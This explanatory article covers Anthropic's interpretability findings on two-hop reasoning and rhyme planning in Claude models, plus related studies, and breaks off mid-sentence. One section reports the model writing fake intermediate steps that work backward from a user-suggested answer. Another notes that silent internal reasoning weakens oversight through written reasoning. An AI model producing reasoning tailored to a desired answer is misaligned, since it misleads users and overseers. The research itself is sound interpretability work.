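# Planning and Multi-Step Reasoning in Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model"

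## What does it mean to say that a model only predicts the next token, and how can that be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads text as a series of tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a line break, and writes one token at a time. The program picks each token using billions of numerical weights, which are set during training rather than written by programmers, and its developers mostly cannot tell from the weights how it arrives at an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, traced the internal steps of one of the company's own models on a range of short tasks. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In one of the paper's two well-known cases, the model activates an internal representation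 of Texas before naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the other, the model writes a rhyming couplet and often represents a candidate rhyme word before it starts the line that ends with that word.

Both cases bear on the common claim that language models "only predict the next token". Perrigo's TIME article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, presented the rhyme result as evidence against the view that these models are sophisticated autocomplete. Chris Olah, an Anthropic cofounder who led the research, told Perrigo that the two sides of this debate lack a productive language for it, and that their real question is about mechanism. The next-token claim combines several different ideas.

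The statement that a model only predicts the next token can be a description of its output. In each forward pass, one run of the model's layers over the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. In this sense the statement is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no experiment is needed to confirm it.

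The phrase can also describe how a model is trained. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The description is accurate but incomplete, because later training has other goals, such as following instructions and giving answers that human raters prefer.

The statement can also be a claim about mechanism, namely that nothing inside the model represents any token beyond the next one. This claim could be false even if the model emits one token per pass and was trained only on next-token prediction. It is the only version that researchers can test by looking inside the model.

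People who argue about the claim often move between these meanings. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The quoted phrase is a fair description of the output, but Harper treats it as settling what happens inside the model. The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes the passage in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument, and calls the idea "highbrow misinformation". Her main argument is about training. When GPT-2, an old model with only pretraining, was asked who was president in 1880, it continued the sentence with invented history and never answered. Current chatbots answer because developers trained them further. A reader replied under the column that later training only shifts the distribution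 of predictions, so every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage. Both are right, the reader about output and Piper about training, but neither point establishes how a model computes its predictions.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that a language model shaped by next-token prediction need not look like a predictor on the inside. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. His example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The study found that the model tracks its place in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one quantity with another. This is much more elaborate than a table of word frequencies, but it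 still serves to predict the very next token, so it leaves open whether anything in the model concerns the tokens after that.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a narrower criticism that is easy to confuse with the claim that a model only predicts the next token. In a conversation with James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a pure language model does no search, meaning that it does not start from a desired end state and use optimisation to find a series of actions that leads there. He acknowledges that some newer systems do a kind of search by generating many candidate texts and having a second network pick the best. A model could represent a rhyme word eight tokens ahead and still not plan in LeCun's more demanding sense.

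### Why next-token training leaves room for planning

Pretraining uses text that already exists. Call its tokens x₁, x₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

L = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t, and p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Since every term concerns a single next token, it is tempting to conclude that training can only reward computation that serves the token immediately ahead.

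That does not follow, because the terms are not independent. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network whose attention layers let the computation at each position use the internal states at earlier positions. The prediction at position 20 therefore depends in part on what the model computed at position 12. When the prediction at position 20 is poor, the training procedure traces the error back through attention and changes the weights so that the computation at position 12 becomes more useful to position 20.

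In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) split the training gradient into terms by position. They treat each position i as having its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change the weights, is the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j. The terms with i = j improve the immediate prediction. The "off-diagonal" terms, with i < j, adjust the computation at earlier positions to reduce the loss at later ones.

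The training text is fixed, so a prediction at position 12 doesn't change what comes at position 20, and the model gains nothing by steering the text toward words that are easy to predict. But it can improve its predictions by anticipating what an author planned. If a poet chose the last word of a line first and wrote the rest to lead up to it, a model with a good early guess at that word will also predict the middle of the line better.

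Wu and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how much later prediction errors shape earlier computation. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to be what later predictions need. For instance, representing that a passage is about cooking helps predict both the next word and the tenth.

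To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models by deleting the off-diagonal terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but nothing in its training has pushed those states to be useful later. How much worse it does than an ordinary model measures pre-caching.

They first tested this on an artificial task where preparing ahead helps. The model reads a stream of random numbers, each with a biased coin flip. Depending on the flip, it must either repeat the current number or return the sum of a sine function of each of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one as each number arrives and add them up when the sum is needed. When the coin called for the sum one time in ten, ordinary models reached a normalised error of 0.016, compared with 0.97 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. The researchers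 also trained probes, simple models that read one quantity out of the network's internal state. In the ordinary models, the probes recovered the sine of the current number, which is not needed for the output at that position.

On natural text the effect was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights had a loss of 3.28 per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions at all had 5.33. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the right token of about one in 27, one in 30 and one in 206. Most of the model's gain from context therefore came from breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching grew with size and was no longer negligible in the largest. These figures are now dated, because the models were tiny, they trained on snippets of 64 tokens, which leave little room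 for long preparation, and pre-caching was already increasing with size.

Later work suggests that the task matters as well as the model's size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation that a model does before its output into a short code, and measured how much information the code carried about each upcoming token. On strings from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also carried a good deal of information about later tokens, and this held for models with ordinary next-token training. However, the code could contain information about a later token without that information affecting what the model writes. Averages over many texts also do not identify which word a model represents ahead of time in a particular line. To identify that word, researchers have to follow the computation on a single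 prompt.

### How Anthropic's method works

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. They alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use many small units, called neurons, to process the information at each position separately.

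It is hard to read a model's computation neuron by neuron because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Neurons probably respond this way because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Anthropic's team therefore studies the model by way of a substitute, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the work of the MLP layers with units that people can read more easily. These units are features: patterns of internal activity that tend to stand for one recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with -it". Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations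 at layer k, and D(k→m) the table of weights by which they contribute to layer m, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer m is

ŷ(m) = Σ D(k→m) a(k), summed over all layers k up to and including m.

Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's imitation and the real output, along with a penalty for feature activity. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at any one token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the March 2025 case studies has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active and judging what those passages have in common.

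The substitute imitates the original model imperfectly. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with their largest transcoder. The substitute's top choice of next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. So for each prompt they study, they add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder missed. They also copy the attention patterns, which set how strongly each position reads each earlier one, from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. With both changes, the substitute's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly. However, nobody can interpret an error node, and the fixed attention patterns show which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

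Once the attention patterns and some scaling factors are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the activation of the earlier feature times a constant. The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph is a diagram of them for one prompt, showing which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. It also includes the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens.

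Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote features for writing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph omits.

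A complete graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group features of similar meaning and role by hand. The diagrams in the published case studies show these groups as a handful of labelled boxes, and Lindsey and colleagues describe such simplifications as "subjectively determined".

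An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which the researchers built to match the original's output. Two systems can reach the same output by different routes, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers test it by steering the real model, which means adding to a feature or suppressing it to see how the output changes. If the graph shows one group of features promoting a second, which promotes the output word, then suppressing the first group should weaken the second and make the word less likely, while features on other branches stay much the same. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, which gave them less freedom to fit the explanation to the result.

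Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because during steering the researchers hold the model's activity at set values up to a chosen layer and let it run freely only after that. Direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically, so they are not evidence for it. After that layer, the graph's predictions can fail, either because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output. If the model writes a different word, anyone can observe that change in the real model without relying on feature labels. The change still does not measure how much the feature contributes without intervention, since the researchers often push features well outside their usual range.

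*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from among these successes, and even in those the researchers believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The paper offers the cases as "existence proofs". A single sound case of a model representing and using a later word refutes the claim that models never do so, but it doesn't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead or whether other models do. When a graph shows no plan, the model may not have made one, or the transcoder may have no feature for it. Enlarging the sample would also be slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the work at a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words.

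## Does the model work out "Texas" on its way from Dallas to Austin?

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would probably reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Researchers call a question that chains two facts a two-hop question, and the unstated middle answer, here Texas, the bridge entity.

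The correct answer alone doesn't show that the model takes both steps. Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text, and the training data may contain a sentence much like the prompt. The model could have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" together make "Austin" likely, without representing Texas. Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe two such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model may have been trained on text containing both the question's subject and its answer, or it may guess an answer because it is frequent.

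### Two routes to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the middle step in an attribution graph of this prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" promote a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both promote a "say Austin" group, which promotes the word "Austin".

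The researchers then suppressed these groups in the real model by setting their features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" itself made the model write words that were not capitals. The model therefore seems to handle the place and the kind of answer separately, as the graph predicts.

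But these results don't rule out the shortcut. If Dallas promoted Austin directly, suppressing Dallas would also make Austin less likely and leave the model to name some other capital. A better test is to change the middle step and keep Dallas in the prompt. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found that California features played the role the Texas features had. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model wrote "Sacramento".

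A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the answer "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", which has no particular connection with Sacramento, so the later part of the computation must have responded to the change from Texas to California. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit, which is plausible because the prompt asks about a state.

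The model has a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas, and the paper describes the two-step reasoning as coexisting with shortcut reasoning. The California swap shows that changing the state can override whatever Dallas contributes directly, but it doesn't show how much each path contributes when the model answers "Austin" without the swap.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

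The Dallas question may also be unusually easy, since it concerns a famous city and a large state. Research on other models had given mixed results. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) reviews this work and reports that Yang and colleagues (2024) found only limited evidence of silent two-step reasoning once they had excluded shortcuts.

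In the same year, Biran and colleagues proposed that the problem is timing. If the model works out "Texas" only in a late layer, and the layers that could look up a state's capital come earlier, the model cannot use the result in the same forward pass. Liu and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2026, because they could sometimes read the final answer from a model's internal state at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, such as "Texas". A direct path to the answer could produce that order. The model also may not use the information at the layer where a researcher can first read it.

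One way to exclude memorised answers is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, which shows that storing two facts is not enough to combine them. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact they already knew. Such a success is strong evidence that the model combined the facts, because no earlier text could have linked the invented subject to the answer.

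Small models trained from scratch show more clearly what else is needed. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and facts about them, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on all the facts and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions it had not seen. With about 20,000 two-hop training questions, the model answered nearly all the new ones correctly, but with the same number of three-hop questions it did little better than guessing. It needed about ten times as many to learn three hops, and a hundred times as many to learn four.

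Most of this growth comes from the number of possible combinations. Each person had 20 kinds of relation to others, which gives 400 two-step chains from any one person but 160,000 four-step chains. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps of the four-hop questions, the original 20,000 examples were enough. Training on easier questions first also reduced the amount of data needed, though the amount still grew with the number of hops.

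The researchers then examined the model that had learned four hops. They used probes to find where it represented each bridge entity, and activation patching, which replaces part of the internal state with the state from another question, to test whether it relied on that representation. They found that the model looked up the bridge entities one after another, in successively deeper layers, as in the Dallas graph but over a longer chain. Each lookup needs its own layers, and a mathematical argument in the paper suggests that the depth this mechanism requires must grow in proportion to the number of hops. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore chain only a limited number of facts this way in a single forward pass.

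Gaps in the training questions can be an obstacle too, not just depth. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on every individual fact in an artificial world, but used only some of those facts in its two-hop training questions. The model later answered new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the final step had also been the final step of a training question. If that fact had appeared only on its own in training, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the model was trained.

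The experiment used abstract symbols, but the explanation is easier to follow with Texas as the example. Suppose a model learns "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact. Because "Texas" is in the text, the lower layers can find "Austin", and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output word. The Dallas question doesn't contain "Texas", so the lower layers have to produce it and the upper layers have to look up the capital. The upper layers never learned to do that lookup from training on the single fact.

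Zhang and colleagues supported this account by measuring what the upper layers do. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final internal state almost perfectly from the state at layer five. The formula did much worse on two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers were still doing substantial computation. The researchers then built a model whose upper and lower halves share the same weights, and passed its internal state through it twice. The layers that had learned to look up a fact from the text could now also look one up from an intermediate result, and the model answered all the types of two-hop question.

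Lin and colleagues trace the failure to a related mismatch in their small models. The internal state for a bridge entity that the model had just worked out was not interchangeable with the state for the same entity when it appeared in the text. They repaired this by adding training examples in which the model repeats each bridge entity, as if it read "Texas" and had to write "Texas". Accuracy on new two-hop questions became almost perfect when the first step used one kind of relation, but it fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining already provides part of this repair, since a language model learns to copy and restate text.

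The repaired models did not reason in two steps, though. Training had given them a direct association between each subject and its final answer, even though the two never appeared together in training. Even a one-layer network could learn this association. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned mainstream language models, correct two-hop answers again coincided with such direct associations. The direct path from Dallas to Austin therefore need not come from a memorised sentence, because training on "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" might be enough to create it. Nor is a correct answer to a new question, by itself, proof of an intermediate step.

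### Silent reasoning in newer models

Anthropic returned to the subject in July 2026 with newer models and a different method, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method does not depend on a transcoder. It looks for internal directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. If h(ℓ, t) is the internal state at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers compute

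J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t′ at or after t

across a thousand varied prompts. This table of numbers describes how a small change at layer ℓ tends to alter the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. Combined with the model's own rule for turning its last layer into words, it gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because it picks out what a direction generally disposes the model to say, as opposed to its effect in one particular text.

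One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much broader evidence than one well-chosen prompt. The failures are harder to interpret, since the model might have reached its answer another way, or the method might capture only part of how the model represents the intermediate entity.

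The direction for "ant" may already contain a little of "6", in which case swapping the animals would also insert the new answer. The California test has the same possible flaw. The researchers checked for this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median, than swapping the answer. This is what one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

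They also compared these directions with the rest of the model's representation of a bridge entity. For 90 two-hop prompts, they estimated the full representation by averaging the model's internal states over other texts that implied the same entity. The part made up of word directions accounted for about 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping everything else changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also kept the word directions from changing. So a small part of the representation, closely tied to words the model could say, matters most for the next step.

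A useful intermediate result should also work for more than one question. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that one edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

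The same method revealed a longer chain in arithmetic. Without writing any steps, Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order, at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model relied on these values at the layers where they appeared. This resembles the layer-by-layer lookup in Yao and colleagues' small models, but it occurred in a large commercial model not built for the purpose.

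To test how much the model depends on these directions, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. On school maths problems, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The written steps could presumably hold results that the model would otherwise have to carry internally.

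How many steps a model can manage without writing them down is a separate question, which can be tested by checking its answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose facts that are rarely related, to make memorised combinations unlikely, and ensured that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

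| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for the model and marked a response wrong if it included reasoning, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

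The filler numbers contain no information about the question. They give the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so they cannot lengthen the chain of steps that one forward pass allows. They may instead help the model find the facts it needs. Another of Greenblatt's tests also suggests that recall is a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables with all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Matching entries in a table is much simpler than recalling facts, but it still requires following the chain.

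Several generations of models have appeared since these tests. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey treats this as a safety concern because developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to notice bad behaviour, and that reasoning becomes less informative as the model does more of it internally. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given more priority to methods that inspect a model's internal state directly.

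## Does the model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

In the Dallas question, the model needs the intermediate result, Texas, to produce the next word. In a rhyming couplet, by contrast, the second line has to make sense after the first and end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first line, and that word comes several tokens after the model starts the second line.

A model that writes one token at a time could write a rhyming line in two ways. It could improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could plan, choosing one or more candidate endings before the line begins and then writing toward one of them. Improvising is simpler but riskier, because the model may produce a line that no rhyming word can sensibly finish.

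Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They thought the attribution graph would contain two parallel paths that met at the last word, one favouring words that fit the meaning and the other favouring words that rhyme. Instead, they found that the model planned ahead, and this result is a little more credible because they weren't looking for it.

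### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took the most probable token at each step and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers then computed an attribution graph for the last word.

Important parts of the graph are on the newline token before the second line. Features on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features on the newline for whole words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model has written any of the second line. Six words later, at "starving", the "rabbit" features on the newline promote a separate group that the researchers labelled "say rabbit", which promotes the word itself. The full graph also has groups for earlier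 sounds in the candidate words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

The paper also describes the model keeping information other than rhyme words on line breaks. When a user makes a harmful request, for instance, features representing the harm are often active on the line breaks between the request and the model's reply. Line breaks and punctuation marks carry little meaning of their own, and the model seems to use them to store information about the surrounding text.

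### Changing the last word

The researchers tested the graph by steering the real model. They first intervened at the newline and measured how the probability of the last word changed. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for the rhyme sound, Perrigo reports, it ended with "jaguar", which makes sense after "starving" but doesn't rhyme with "grab it". When they injected a "green" feature they had found in a different poem, the model ended the line with "green".

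They then tried the same steering at other tokens, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green" at one position at a time, and measured the probability of a different last word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that steering just before the last word could change the ending even in a model that improvises, because it can act directly on the choice of that word. An effect from steering at the newline, several tokens earlier, is much harder to reconcile with improvisation.

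More surprisingly, steering just before the last word had no effect, probably because the "green" feature represents the word without directly promoting it as the next token. The feature is active wherever the word appears in a text, even when it is misspelled. To write a planned word, the model probably has to retrieve it from the newline and pass it to a second group of features, like the "say rabbit" group in the graph.

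The position test is also the weakest part of the evidence. Jacopin points out that it covers only one poem and that the paper gives no figure for the steering strength. Stronger steering might have had effects at other tokens too, so the finding that only the newline matters is limited to that poem and the strength used.

### Writing towards the ending

A model could store "rabbit" at the newline, write the middle of the line without using it, and retrieve it at the end. To find out whether the planned word also affects the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, this time for "like", the fourth word of the line.

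In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a", which makes the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed this part of the line to suit "habit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewritten line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Hunger can be called a habit but only compared to a rabbit, so the two endings need different wording from the fourth word on.

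The researchers next repeated their earlier interventions and let the model write a whole new second line. They drew 500 samples in each experiment to estimate how often each final word came up. The model restructured the line to lead up to the new ending, rather than just replacing the last word of the old sentence.

To see whether this worked beyond the carrot couplet, they injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without steering the model continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote:

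> Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit.

The line starts with the same word as before but then describes a scene that could include a rabbit. It no longer rhymes, so the injected word overrode the rhyme the model would otherwise have completed.

Other lines fit less well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends with "hare", so the researchers either counted close synonyms or included the example by mistake. If they counted synonyms, the 70% figure partly measures how often the model ended on the right idea, and the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Even so, the effect is large, because neither injected word is a natural ending for most of these poems.

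### Why the researchers call it planning

A later word can be readable from a model's internal state even if the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many later numbers, but producing them takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit the later word.

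They illustrate the second condition with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation would not have shaped the wording before "Austin". In the carrot couplet, by contrast, the model writes "like" partly because it already represents "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen describe the Haiku study as the first to give causal evidence of planning in a language model. Ameisen worked on both papers, so this assessment is not independent.

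Lindsey and colleagues give similar reasons for calling this planning. They argue that the model does more than predict its own future output, because it has more than one candidate rhyme active before the line begins, and pushing the model towards one or the other changes what it writes. It also works backwards from the chosen rhyme to the words before it.

Having two candidates is weak evidence by itself, because a forecast can also assign probabilities to several outcomes. The interventions are more persuasive, because suppressing the "rabbit" features would leave the line unchanged if they were only a forecast of the ending, with no influence on it.

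The plan is still very simple. Haiku seems to represent the possible endings in parallel, each with its own features. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that more complex plans could work this way, since a model can't have a ready-made feature for every possible plan. They presume that features can combine to represent a larger plan, but leave open how this happens.

### Could the newline hold only the rhyme sound?

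A more modest interpretation is that the newline stores only the required sound, something like "end in -it", and the model picks the word when it reaches the end of the line. The model would still be preparing for a later token, but it would not have chosen its rhyme before writing the line. This is plausible because Hanna and Ameisen found that models in the open Qwen-3 family keep track of the rhyme sound but do little backward planning.

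The results for Haiku don't fit the idea that the newline holds only a rhyme sound, however. "Rabbit" and "habit" share that sound, so there would be no separate representation of "rabbit" to suppress. Yet suppressing "rabbit" produced another word with the right sound, while suppressing the sound produced an animal that doesn't rhyme. The effect on "like" is also hard to explain by sound alone, since "habit" rhymes just as well and doesn't need a comparison.

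The researchers put "green" into the model themselves, so that result shows that the model can use a particular word placed at the newline, even one that doesn't rhyme with "grab it", but not that it had placed one there on its own. The test on 25 poems has the same limitation. To show that the model relies on a word it chose itself, researchers have to suppress that word and see the line change, and the suppression results that the paper describes in detail come from the carrot couplet. For that couplet, the case against the sound-only interpretation is strong. The 25 poems make it likely that the later part of the mechanism, from the newline to the finished line, is general, but they provide little evidence of how often the model chooses a word at the newline by itself.

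### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The paper's other example of working backwards comes from written reasoning about arithmetic. Haiku was asked to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. The prompt suggested an answer of 4, which the user claimed to have worked out by hand. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the attribution graph indicates that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at those instead. On a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. As in the couplet, a later goal determined an earlier step, but here the goal came from the prompt rather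 than the model. The graph doesn't show why the model used the suggested answer.

### How often does Haiku plan a rhyme?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the planned word or the model may not have planned one, and they can't tell which. The paper reports this figure in a side note and doesn't say how many poems they investigated.

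The 70% success rate is the share of cases in which the model followed a word that researchers had injected. It could be just as high if the model usually improvised when left alone, so it doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right. A successful rhyme doesn't settle this either, because improvisation can also produce one. Settling it would take a method that can find a planned word even when the transcoder has no feature for it.

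Maar and colleagues add that the evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one proprietary model, so outside researchers can't reproduce it. Later attempts to find the mechanism in other models have had mixed results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the carrot couplet to Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6 and changed its rhyme by intervening at the newline in about half of their attempts. Jacopin could not reproduce the newline effect in several small open models.

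## Do other models plan their rhymes too?

Four studies in 2026 looked for rhyme planning in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their findings range from planning in every model tested to no sign of a plan at the newline. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as planning and where it looked for it.

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 32 billion parameters, or weights. They used averages instead of a transcoder. For each of ten rhymes they had 85 first lines, and they recorded the model's internal state at the end of each line. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they computed

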